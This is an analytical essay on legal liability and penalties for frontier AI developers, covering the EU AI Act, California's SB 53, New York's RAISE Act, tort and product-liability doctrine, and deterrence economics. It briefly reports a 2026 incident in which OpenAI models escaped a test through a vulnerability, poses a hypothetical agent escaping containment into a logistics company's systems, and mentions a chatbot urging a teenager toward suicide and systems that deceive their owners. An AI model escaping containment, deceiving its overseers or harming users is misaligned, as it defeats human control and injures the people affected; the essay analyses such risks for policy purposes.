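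A company needs some support for its doubts about a regulator's evidence. In 2008 the European Commission fined the energy company E.ON Energie €38 million because a seal that inspectors had placed on a door overnight showed signs of tampering. E.ON suggested innocent explanations, such as vibrations or the age of the seal. The Court of Justice upheld the fine in 2012, reasoning that a company cannot defeat otherwise sufficient evidence just by raising the possibility that something made it unreliable. An AI developer that blamed an alarming test result on a faulty log would likewise need some support for that claim.

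EU judges usually defer to the Commission on complex technical questions, but they check whether its evidence is accurate and complete. In 2022 the General Court annulled a €1.06 billion fine against Intel because the Commission's economic analysis of the company's rebates was incomplete, and the Court of Justice upheld that judgment in 2024. Judges will probably examine the AI Office's model evaluations in a similar way. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Court of Justice can also increase a fine, so a developer takes some risk by challenging one.

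### The attorney general's case for a civil penalty

California's attorney general has less to prove. SB 53's penalty clause covers missing documents, unreported incidents, failures to follow a developer's own framework, and misleading statements, and it mentions neither intent nor negligence. In California civil cases, the enforcer normally needs to show only that a violation more likely than not occurred.

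The prohibition covers materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how the developer manages it, and whether the developer follows its framework. A statement is exempt if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a developer announces that its model offers no meaningful help with biological weapons, and outside experts later find that it does. The exception should protect the developer if it had run the usual tests and believed the results. If it sincerely believed the claim but had never tested the model, the statement was probably not reasonable.

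This exception covers only statements. A developer that honestly forgot to run a promised test has still violated its framework, although a court may consider the honest mistake when it decides how severe the violation was.

The wording of the framework can decide such a case. A promise to test every model for cyberattack skills before release is easy to check, but the attorney general would struggle to prove that a developer broke a promise to consider further safeguards "where appropriate". A developer may also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The attorney general would then have to judge the developer's later conduct by the weaker promises.

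New York's RAISE Act penalizes nearly the same conduct. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. To enforce that ban, the attorney general would have had to prove in court how dangerous a model was. The final version dropped the ban, which left the attorney general with cases that are easier to prove but removed the kind of case that mattered most for safety.

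### The four elements of a tort claim

A person who sues for negligence must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care and failed to meet it, that this failure caused their loss, and that the law compensates that kind of loss. Lawfare describes negligence as the default American rule and product liability as a stricter, specialized one. A product liability claimant must prove a defect in the product instead of a lack of care. Each element is harder to prove for AI than for a car or a ladder.

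Courts have not yet settled how careful an AI developer must be. They could consider what other developers do, but common practice is not decisive. In a 1932 case about the tugboat *T.J. Hooper*, a federal appeals court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs lacked working radios, even though most tugs had none. A radio was cheap compared with the cargo. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites the case to argue that voluntary standards already have legal force through tort law. The paper mentions the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. A court could admit that framework as evidence of reasonable practice, but it describes general processes for managing risk, so a jury could not learn from it how securely a developer should isolate an agent during a test.

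Several companies usually contribute to an AI product. One trains the model, another builds an application on it, a third deploys it, and a user gives the instructions. Eastland (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that both the developer and the user shape what a model does, and that few precedents show who must pay. Each company can blame the others. Contracts between them may also move the cost to whoever has the least bargaining power. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for stricter AI rules, complains in a 2026 summary of its model liability bill that developers push liability onto small firms that cannot test or fix the underlying model.

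Courts have sometimes allowed claims against the vendor of a system that another company deployed. PYMNTS cites a case against Workday, whose software screens job applicants. A court let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that the software acted as the employers' agent, which could make Workday directly liable. The ruling concerned employment law, so it offers only limited help to someone suing for negligence.

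Misuse by a third party makes duty and causation harder to prove. American courts generally do not require a company to protect strangers from other people's crimes, and OpenAI relies on that principle in the Florida State University case. But a company can be liable if its own conduct made the harm foreseeable. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered prizes to the first listeners to find a disc jockey as he drove around the city. Two teenagers racing after him forced another car off the road and killed its driver. The California Supreme Court held the station liable because it had created the risk. Someone injured in an AI-assisted attack would argue that releasing a model with few safeguards created a similar risk.

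Models also give different answers to the same question, and even a careful developer's model will sometimes give a dangerous one. A single dangerous answer therefore does not prove that a model is badly designed. Suppose a careless developer's model gives a dangerous answer three times in every thousand attempts, and proper training would have reduced that to two. The carelessness accounts for one in three of the dangerous answers, so no claimant can show that proper training would probably have prevented the one they received, and all of them may lose. If proper training would have reduced the rate to one in a thousand, the carelessness would account for two in three, and every claimant could meet the same test.

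The legal scholar Maarten Herbosch thinks existing law can handle such problems. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, he compares them to medical malpractice cases in which the patient might have died even with proper treatment. Some American states let the patient's family recover part of the loss when a doctor's mistake reduced the chance of survival. Courts could extend this approach to AI, but they have mostly confined it to medicine.

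Finally, the law may not compensate the claimant's loss. American courts readily award damages for injury, death or damage to property, but much less readily for purely financial loss. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015, the California Supreme Court held that local businesses could not recover the income they lost when residents moved away. If an AI agent disrupts a company's computers without damaging anything, the company may face the same objection.

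### Two tests for a design defect

Product liability law traditionally distinguishes between manufacturing defects, inadequate warnings and bad design. The manufacturing category fits software poorly because every copy is the same. Herbosch proposes treating flawed training data as a manufacturing defect, but most claims over chatbots concern their design or the lack of warnings.

American courts use two tests for defective design. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-benefit test, it is defective if the dangers of the design outweigh its benefits. Courts applying this second test consider whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost.

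California allows claimants to use either test. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), its Supreme Court held that once a claimant shows the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Many other states leave the burden with the claimant, who must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger.

The California Supreme Court held in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) that the consumer expectations test applies only when jurors can judge a product's safety from everyday experience. The test suits a case about a chatbot that encourages a teenager to harm himself, because jurors know what they would expect from a homework helper. Few people know how well a model should resist a skilled attacker, so the test suits a case about a cyberattack much less well.

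Under the risk-benefit test, claimants may do best to focus on the safeguards around a model, because it is hard to show how different training would have changed one answer. An expert can show that a safeguard, such as an age check or a system that automatically ends conversations about suicide, was available, cheap and effective, particularly if a competitor already used it. The developer can reply that such measures would also block harmless conversations.

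Some bills would write these tests into law. Senator Dick Durbin's AI LEAD Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025) would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, it covers bad design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and unreasonably dangerous defects. Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, lists factors for deciding whether a model is defective, because existing rules have produced "inconsistent results" for software. According to the institute's summary, these factors include mechanisms for human control. The bill would also stop developers from escaping liability by arguing that a model acted on its own. A California law that took effect in January 2026 already bans that defense, but defendants can still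 dispute causation, foreseeability and fault.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive uses a test closer to the consumer expectations test. A product counts as defective if it is less safe than people may rightly expect or than the law demands. Judges must consider the needs of the product's intended users and its ability to keep learning after release. The claimant does not have to propose a better design.

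### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose users talk to chatbots with different personalities. His favorite chatbot imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google, which had close ties to the company, in federal court in Florida. According to the Transparency Coalition, a campaign group, she alleged that the chatbot held abusive, sexual conversations with Sewell and urged him to kill himself.

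The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. They argued that the app was a service rather than a product and that the First Amendment's protection of speech barred the claims. In May 2025 she allowed most of the case to continue, including claims against Google.

Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages or let them report problems, but not for claims about the ideas and expressions in the conversations. The distinction matters because courts have long refused to apply product liability to ideas in books and films. A claimant can avoid the problem by suing over a missing safeguard rather than a particular statement, though the two are hard to separate when the case is about a conversation.

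Conway accepted that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that a chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) deserved constitutional protection. She left open whether they could do so later.

They never had to, because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury had decided whether the app was defective or caused Sewell's death. The ruling is influential, and UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* presents it as a sign that courts are starting to treat AI systems as products. But it is one trial judge's decision, made before either side had proved anything, and it does not bind other courts.

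### Section 230 and freedom of speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents American courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This is why people generally cannot sue a social network over another user's post. The law does not protect a company that is even partly responsible for creating or developing the information.

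A chatbot writes its own answers, so its developer seems to be at least partly responsible for them. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested this at the Supreme Court's 2023 hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, remarking that AI-generated content goes beyond selecting what others have written. Section 230's two principal sponsors have also said that it does not protect generative AI. A developer could still argue that an answer merely repeats a website or completes what the user asked for. That argument is stronger when a search summary quotes its sources than when a chatbot has held months of intimate conversation with a user.

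Courts have had few chances to decide whether section 230 covers a chatbot's own words, and as of early December 2026, no federal appeals court appears to have ruled on it. Character Technologies did not use section 230 in its motion to dismiss Garcia's case. OpenAI raised it among its defenses in *Raine*, where it remains undecided. Congress might act first. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft AI bill of March 2026 would end section 230 altogether, according to PYMNTS.

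European courts face a similar question, because EU law also protects services that host other people's content. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a June 2026 ruling in which a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. Google had argued that users could check the answers themselves, but the court regarded the summaries as an expression of Google's own business.

Section 230 and the First Amendment give a developer little help when its agent breaks into a computer, because the lawsuit isn't about what the agent wrote. The First Amendment may matter more to public enforcers. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social networks report how they moderated some kinds of content, finding that it probably compelled speech. A developer could challenge SB 53's publication duties on similar grounds. The state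 would reply that these duties require facts about a dangerous product, which governments have more freedom to demand.

### The presumptions in Article 10

The EU's Product Liability Directive keeps the burden of proof on the claimant but eases it through presumptions, which the defendant can rebut. Under Article 10, a court must presume that a product was defective in three situations:

- The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence as the court had ordered.
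- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use.

If the claimant establishes a defect and the harm is typical of such a defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the harm. Suppose a health app recommends ten times the correct dose of a medicine and a user who follows the advice has an overdose. The user would not have to rule out every other cause.

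Under Article 10, the court must also presume a defect, causation or both if the claimant would find them excessively difficult to prove despite the disclosed evidence, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. The claimant first has to show that the defect or causal link to be presumed is likely. According to the directive's recitals, someone suing over an AI system does not have to explain how it works or how its characteristics make causation harder to prove.

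This could help a great deal in countries such as Germany, where judges normally have to be convinced of a fact rather than find it probable. It would help an American claimant less, since they already need to show only that something is more likely than not. National judges will also have to decide what counts as excessive difficulty, and they may disagree.

### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its activity causes even if it was careful and its product had no defect. American courts already apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. To count as abnormally dangerous, an activity must be uncommon and create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

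Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has argued for extending this rule to the most dangerous AI development. His *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026) calls for three legal changes to make companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, he favors liability because it grows with the danger a company creates. A court judging negligence asks whether the developer failed to take a known precaution. If nobody yet knows how to make a model safe, a developer can take every known precaution, release it anyway and leave victims to bear the loss. Under strict liability the developer bears that loss, so it has a reason to research better precautions or delay the release.

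In the 2026 incident at Hugging Face, OpenAI's models got out through a previously unknown vulnerability, according to Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026). OpenAI could therefore argue that reasonable care would not have stopped them. But it had also reduced the models' normal restrictions for the test, and a claimant could answer that this called for stronger containment. Under strict liability, the claimant would not have to prove that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care.

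The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), another model state bill, would impose strict liability on frontier developers, but only for catastrophic harm. The institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence or a defect when the developer holds the evidence. American claimants can get much of that evidence through discovery, which weakens the argument, but they still need expensive experts to assess it.

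Critics object mainly to applying the rule broadly. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) accepts that many AI harms seem impossible to fit into other theories of tort, but rejects strict liability for all of them. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* warns that even ordinary tort liability could bring the software industry's growth to "a dramatic halt". That concern has some force for everyday software, whose makers cannot foresee every use, but much less against a rule confined to catastrophes. Applying the existing doctrine to writing software would be a large change for judges to make, so legislation seems the more likely route.

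Under strict liability, a claimant would still have to prove causation by showing that the model contributed to the attack and that the attacker could not have done the same without it.

### The CLAIM Act and its rivals

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House adviser David Sacks say that existing liability law is a better way to make AI safe than new rules. Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Weil doubts that existing law does this. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that Weil warned an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, without anyone being legally responsible. The main federal hacking statute requires intent, which is hard to prove when an agent acts without instructions.

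On 7 October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act (Targeted News Service). Lawmakers circulate such drafts for comment before introducing a bill. The act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm by their agents even if they had taken reasonable care. This would remove the dispute over the standard of care. It would help most in cases like the Hugging Face incident, where the victim had no contract with the developer and had done nothing to cause the problem.

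A narrower bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. It would cover both the developers and the operators of agents and impose criminal as well as civil liability, according to Graham (2026), *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. A claimant would no longer have to persuade a court that a duty exists, but would still have to prove what limits were reasonable. Hawley promoted the idea at a Senate hearing on 30 September. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described his position as at odds with much of his party and the White House.

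A third proposal could take enforcement powers away from the states. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. If SB 53 were among them, California's attorney general would lose the ability to bring a case that is easy to prove, and courts would take years to settle the meaning of the general duty that replaced it.

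### An escaped agent in three cases

Suppose a large Californian developer, which already sells models in the EU, is testing a new agent. The agent escapes the test environment and enters the systems of a French logistics company. Nobody is hurt, but the company spends €2 million investigating the intrusion, rebuilding its systems and compensating customers for late deliveries. The developer had promised in its published framework to run such tests without internet access.

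| What the case requires | AI Act fine | SB 53 civil penalty | Negligence claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who brings it | European Commission | California's attorney general | The logistics company |
| Duty | Assess and mitigate systemic risks, protect the model and report serious incidents | Follow the published framework | Take reasonable care not to harm outsiders |
| Breach | Inadequate assessment or containment, or failure to report a serious incident | The test had internet access | Containment weaker than a reasonable developer would have used |
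| State of mind | Intent or negligence | None | None beyond the lack of reasonable care |
| Causation | Not required | Not required | Better containment would have stopped the agent |
| The €2 million loss | Not required, but may raise the fine | Not required, but may raise the penalty | The company must prove the amount and that the law compensates it |
| Developer's best defense | The Act excludes testing before release | The framework's promise did not cover this test | Nobody could have foreseen how the agent would escape |

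The attorney general has the simplest case, only because the framework contains a specific promise. The Commission can rely on broader duties, but must first address the exemption for research and testing.

Causation is easier for the logistics company to prove than for most claimants in AI cases, because no criminal chose to misuse the model and computer logs can connect the agent to the intrusion. The company's location also helps. A court in an EU country would normally apply the law of the place where the damage occurred, and French law compensates financial losses caused by someone's fault. A company in California with the same losses might recover only those it could connect to damaged property.

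The Product Liability Directive would not help, because the victim is a company and the developer had not yet put the agent on the market. Ramakrishnan, in an article for the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, likewise identifies internal deployment as a gap in American product liability. A strict liability law for catastrophes would not cover a €2 million loss either. Of these proposals, the CLAIM Act would help a similar victim in the United States the most, because the victim would no longer have to prove that the developer had been careless.

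## What the developer pays, and whether it deters

A developer that expects to lose a case may still break the rule if losing costs less than complying. A large developer that fails to run a safety test it promised risks a penalty of up to $1 million in California and up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the EU. Private claimants can collect much more than $1 million, but usually only after the failure to test has contributed to an injury.

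### How large a sanction has to be

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard model of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). He assumed that people break a rule when they gain more from the breach than they expect to lose by it. Let G be what a breach is worth to a developer, F the sanction, and p the probability that the developer ends up paying it. The expected cost of the breach is p × F, so the sanction deters only if

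p × F > G, or equivalently F > G / p.

If a breach saves a developer $10 million and leads to a fine one time in four, the fine must be more than $40 million to deter it.

The probability that the developer pays, p, is usually low because a regulator must discover the breach, decide to pursue it, prove it and defend the decision in court. If each step succeeds two times in three, the developer pays only about one time in five. Nobody can estimate p for the AI Act from experience because the Commission has not yet opened a formal case.

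Courts normally base damages on the victim's harm rather than the developer's gain, so the formula is different. If a breach causes harm H and the developer pays damages D with probability p, it expects to pay p × D. For the developer to account for the whole harm, p × D must equal H, so D must equal H / p. Suppose the victims of a $100 million accident win one time in four. With damages of $100 million, the developer expects to pay only $25 million and would not spend $30 million on a precaution that prevents the accident. With damages of $400 million, it would expect to pay $100 million and would take the precaution.

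A fine above G / p makes a breach unprofitable, however much it saves the developer. Damages of H / p leave the developer to decide whether to breach but make it pay for the harm on average, so it gains only from breaches that save it more than the harm they do to others. A legislature that wants every frontier model tested should prefer the fine. Damages are better suited to decisions that no regulator knows enough to make, such as how cautious a chatbot should be about medical questions.

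Real companies do not follow the model exactly. Bad publicity can hurt more than the sanction itself, while a fine due in five years hurts less than one due today. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists distortions in the frontier AI industry, including a race for market share, overconfident founders and the hope of a government bailout. All three would make a given penalty less effective than the model predicts.

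### The European fine

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any company with turnover below €500 million. For a start-up with turnover of €10 million, that is one and a half times its annual turnover. The Act sets a higher maximum, 7 percent or €35 million, for prohibited uses of AI such as social scoring.

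Article 101 does not specify whether a developer's turnover includes that of its parent company. Including it could greatly raise the maximum fine for a laboratory that belongs to a large technology group. EU competition law includes the parent's turnover if the parent exercised decisive influence over the subsidiary.

The fine must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", but Article 101 contains no formula for turning the gravity and duration of an infringement into a sum. Competition law also requires the Commission to consider gravity and duration, but the Commission has published a method for doing so, which European Commission's *Fines for breaking EU Competition Law* (2021) summarizes:

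1. Take the company's yearly sales of the product concerned and multiply them by a percentage of up to 30, depending on gravity. Cartels usually get 15 to 20 percent.
2. Multiply the result by the number of years the infringement lasted.
3. For a cartel, add a one-time "entry fee" of 15 to 25 percent of a year's sales, so that even a short cartel is expensive.
4. Raise the fine for aggravating factors, such as a repeat offense, or lower it for mitigating ones.
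5. Reduce the total to 10 percent of the company's overall yearly turnover if it is higher than that.

For a company that took part in a cartel for four years and had €1 billion of relevant sales, the Commission might start with 18 percent of those sales, or €180 million. Multiplying by four years gives €720 million, and adding an entry fee of 18 percent of sales brings the fine to €900 million. If the company's total turnover is €6 billion, the cap reduces the fine to €600 million. The Commission can then take off 10 percent if the company settles, in addition to any leniency reduction. A company in serious financial trouble can also ask for a lower fine, but the Commission grants this only in exceptional circumstances.

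The method relies on sales because a cartel that overcharges on more sales does more harm. That reasoning doesn't apply well to AI safety, since a model with few customers can help with a biological weapon as effectively as a popular one. Duration is also a poor measure of danger when a developer tests a model two months late and finds a serious problem. If the Commission writes a method for AI fines, it would do better to give most weight to the severity of the risk that the developer failed to assess.

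The Commission has long experience of imposing large fines. It imposed more than €42 billion in competition fines between May 2004 and August 2024, according to EU Reporter's *Commission publishes findings of evaluation of EU antitrust enforcement framework* (2024).

### The American caps

SB 53's civil penalty depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation (Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). New York and Illinois set the same maximum for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In both states, a developer that operates without filing its registration statement also risks $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

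The 2026 amendments cut New York's caps tenfold, from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. California's legislature had made the same tenfold cut in SB 53 before passing it.

Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, on 24 September 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that it would create an AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce and allow civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

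### A breach that saves $50 million

Suppose a developer with a worldwide turnover of $30 billion can save $50 million by skipping lengthy safety tests and releasing its model early. If it has a one in five chance of paying a penalty, the penalty must exceed $50 million divided by 0.2, or $250 million, to deter it.

| Law | Maximum penalty for this developer | Expected cost at p = 0.2 | More than $50 million? |
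|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 3 percent of turnover | $900 million | $180 million | Yes |
| EU competition law, 10 percent (for comparison) | $3 billion | $600 million | Yes |
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $0.2 million | No |
| RAISE Act or Illinois law, one later violation | $3 million | $0.6 million | No |
| Schatz–Warner bill, one violation lasting a year | $91 million | $18 million | No |

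The European maximum fine is well above what is needed to deter the breach. A fine of just over $250 million, less than 1 percent of turnover, would be enough if the developer expected it. But if developers came to expect fines of only $100 million, the breach would be profitable, whatever the legal maximum.

California's $1 million penalty for a single violation is about 18 minutes of this developer's revenue, and would not deter it even if the attorney general caught every violation. New York's original cap of $30 million for a later violation would also have been too low, because the expected cost to the developer would have been $6 million. These penalties can still deter breaches that save a developer very little. Filing an incident report costs almost nothing, so a small fine plus embarrassment may be enough to make a developer file one, unless the report would reveal something damaging.

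### Counting violations

All three state laws cap penalties per violation but don't define how to count violations. A developer that skips tests on three models has probably committed at least three violations. An attorney general might argue that each missing test, or each day without one, counts separately.

The $50 million breach would become unprofitable in California at 251 violations, each fined the full $1 million, assuming that the developer pays for all of them or none. In New York it would take 85, if every violation after the first is fined as a later violation. A developer that breaks many specific promises over a long period could conceivably reach either number, but one that skips a single series of tests could not.

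California courts have sometimes counted violations generously under other statutes. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties over the marketing of pelvic mesh implants, accepting a count of roughly 240,000 deceptive communications at $1,250 each. A court would be much less willing to count every reader of a misleading safety report as a violation when each violation can cost $1 million. A thousand readers would then expose the developer to $1 billion in penalties, and the developer would argue that the total violates the constitutional ban on excessive fines.

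The attorney general may also be able to use California's older Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation for unlawful or deceptive business practices. A developer that made a false safety claim to 200,000 customers could in principle face $500 million in penalties. It would object that SB 53 sets its own penalty for such statements, and no court seems to have decided the question.

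Daily penalties avoid much of this argument, and they grow the longer the enforcer takes to discover the breach. Under the Schatz–Warner bill, a single violation would have to last more than 1,000 days for the penalty to deter the $50 million breach, or just over 500 days if there were two violations at once.

### What claimants can collect

Private claimants can ask for three kinds of damages, and only some of them can exceed the harm.

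**Compensatory damages** cover the claimant's loss, such as medical bills, lost income and, in most legal systems, pain and suffering. American law sets no general cap on them, though some states limit awards for pain and suffering in certain cases. In Europe, the old Product Liability Directive let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products at €70 million or more, but the new directive removes that option.

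If a developer saves $50 million by skipping tests that would have prevented $400 million of harm, and the victims' lawsuit has a one in ten chance of success, the developer can expect to pay $40 million in damages on average. This is less than it saved, so the lawsuit does not deter the breach. Damages of just over $500 million would deter it, but the developer's expected damages would equal the full $400 million of harm only if a successful claimant could collect $4 billion.

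The calculation assumes that harm is certain. If skipping the tests leads to the $400 million accident only one time in ten, the expected cost of a lawsuit falls to $4 million and the expected harm to $40 million, which is less than the tests cost. An economist might conclude that the tests are not worth running. The EU could still impose its maximum fine for skipping them, though a fine that large makes sense only if the rule requiring the tests is justified.

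Taxes weaken the deterrent effect of damages a little further, because American companies can usually deduct damages from taxable income but not fines paid to a government. At the federal corporate rate of 21 percent, a $400 million award costs a profitable company $316 million after tax, while a $900 million fine costs the full amount. Legal fees make lawsuits a stronger deterrent, because a developer pays them even when it wins.

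**Punitive damages** can make up for cases in which a developer escapes liability. In California, the claimant needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, not just ordinary carelessness, and a company is generally liable for them only if a senior decision-maker was involved. Most EU countries do not award punitive damages.

The US Constitution also limits the size of punitive damages. The Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. At that ratio, a developer that owes $400 million in compensatory damages would pay $4 billion in total, which is what the formula requires when one claim in ten succeeds. If fewer claims succeed, the formula requires more than the Constitution usually allows. The Court added that when compensatory damages are large, punitive damages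 may be limited to an equal sum, which would be enough only if at least half of claims succeed.

**Statutory damages** do not depend on the amount of loss. Under California's companion chatbot law, 100,000 injured users could claim at least $1,000 each, or $100 million in total. That is a hundred times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53, though an arbitration clause could prevent most of those users from claiming. A legislature could set a fixed sum large enough to make up for a claim's low chance of success, but it would have to guess that chance in advance.

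### Shavell's four conditions

A fine for skipping a test and damages for an accident give a developer different incentives. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the law professor and economist Steven Shavell identified four considerations for choosing between regulation and liability: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. In his analysis, liability is better if companies know more than the government, while regulation is better if they cannot pay or are unlikely to be sued.

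Developers know their own models better than regulators do, which is a reason to favor liability. A company that expects to pay for accidents will use what it knows to prevent them, including facts it would not volunteer to the AI Office. But a developer may not understand its model's dangers either, and governments know more about some threats, such as how terrorists try to obtain pathogens. A regulator can also compare test results from many companies. State laws that let developers write their own safety frameworks use the companies' knowledge, but they also let the companies choose how much to promise.

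The largest developers could pay for most ordinary accidents, including many that cause just over $1 billion in damage (the threshold in the American frontier laws), but not for a pandemic. A fine for skipping a test can be large enough to deter and still small enough to collect, which favors regulation for the worst risks.

**Escaping suit.** Shavell's concern that those who cause harm may escape suit applies strongly to AI-assisted crime. Victims may never learn which model an attacker used, and may be unable to prove that the attack depended on it. A family with a record of a chatbot conversation has a much better chance of suing successfully. Regulation is therefore more important for misuse by third parties than for harm to a model's own users.

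Liability has an advantage in administrative cost because courts become involved only after someone is hurt, while a regulator must supervise safe companies as well as dangerous ones. This advantage is small for frontier AI because there are few companies to supervise (the AI Office sent its first requests to just over 30) and a single lawsuit over model safety can require months of expert work. New York and Illinois also charge large developers, rather than taxpayers, for the cost of running their frontier AI laws.

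For catastrophic risks, developers' limited ability to pay and their chance of escaping suit therefore favor regulation, while differences in knowledge favor regulation in some ways and liability in others, and liability's cost advantage is small. The case for liability is much stronger for injuries to users. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) found that using both is generally better than using either alone, because regulators know too little and injurers do not always pay.

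Gabriel Weil puts more weight on liability, arguing in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that it directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people. He was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see tort law mostly as a "gap-filler" until governments introduce proper regulation. They disagree partly over how soon regulators will know enough to write good rules. Weil's argument is more persuasive where safety requires a judgment that only the developer can make than where the state wants a known test carried out.

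In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil also writes that liability alone cannot solve public good problems. Safety research benefits every developer, including those that did not pay for it, so each company has a reason to do too little, however large the damages are. Fines for skipping tests don't solve this either. Public funding for research would address it more directly.

### When the harm exceeds the developer's assets

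A company is judgment-proof if its assets are too small to pay for the harm it may cause. It can't lose more than it owns, so it has no more financial reason to prevent an accident a hundred times worse than one that would just bankrupt it.

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets releases a model that has a one in a thousand chance of causing $200 billion in damage. The expected harm is $200 million, but the developer can pay only $20 billion, so its own expected loss is at most $20 million. A $50 million safeguard that removes the risk would be worth $200 million to society, but the developer would lose money by installing it. Neither strict liability nor multiplied damages would help, because the developer cannot pay even the original sum.

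The problem starts at much lower sums for small companies. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes start-ups with very little money that offer automated legal help to thousands of customers. One systematic error could affect all of a start-up's customers at once and cause losses many times greater than the company's assets.

No company is large enough to pay for the harm from the worst AI disasters. US regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when they assess new rules. At that rate, a pandemic that killed a million people would cause $13 trillion of harm in deaths alone. Lawsuits would be impossible after an AI disaster that killed everyone.

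A fine imposed before any accident avoids most of this difficulty. The developer with $20 billion in assets can afford a $900 million fine for failing to install the safeguard, and the Commission can collect it while the company is still solvent. If the developer has a one in five chance of paying, the expected fine is $180 million, more than enough to justify spending $50 million on the safeguard. The regulator still has to know that the safeguard was necessary, as in Shavell's first condition.

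### Punitive damages for near misses

When a smaller accident reveals the risk of a harm that no one could ever compensate, Weil would make the developer pay for that harm in advance. In the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he explained the idea as a way to sue over disasters that are "nearly catastrophic". Victims would receive ordinary compensation, and the court would add punitive damages for the much larger disaster the developer had risked.

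The calculation follows the same logic as H / p. If a model has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 billion accident and a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe through the same weakness, the expected harm from the catastrophe is $100 million. If the developer pays for this risk only when the smaller accident happens, the punitive damages must be $100 million divided by 1 percent, or $10 billion. The developer then expects to pay $100 million in punitive damages and has a reason to fix the weakness before release.

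The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a related rule, under which punitive damages would multiply with the number of warning signs involved in an accident, such as a system that improved itself or deceived its owner. Courts could count warning signs more easily than they could estimate the chance of a catastrophe, but the damages would be less closely tied to the actual risk.

A serious practical objection to Weil's rule is that judges and juries would have to estimate probabilities that experts disagree about enormously. If the jury in this example put the chance of catastrophe at one in 100,000, the award would fall to $1 billion. At one in 1,000, it would rise to $100 billion, more than most developers could pay. Weil can reply that regulators and insurers face the same uncertainty, and that a court at least has an actual accident to examine.

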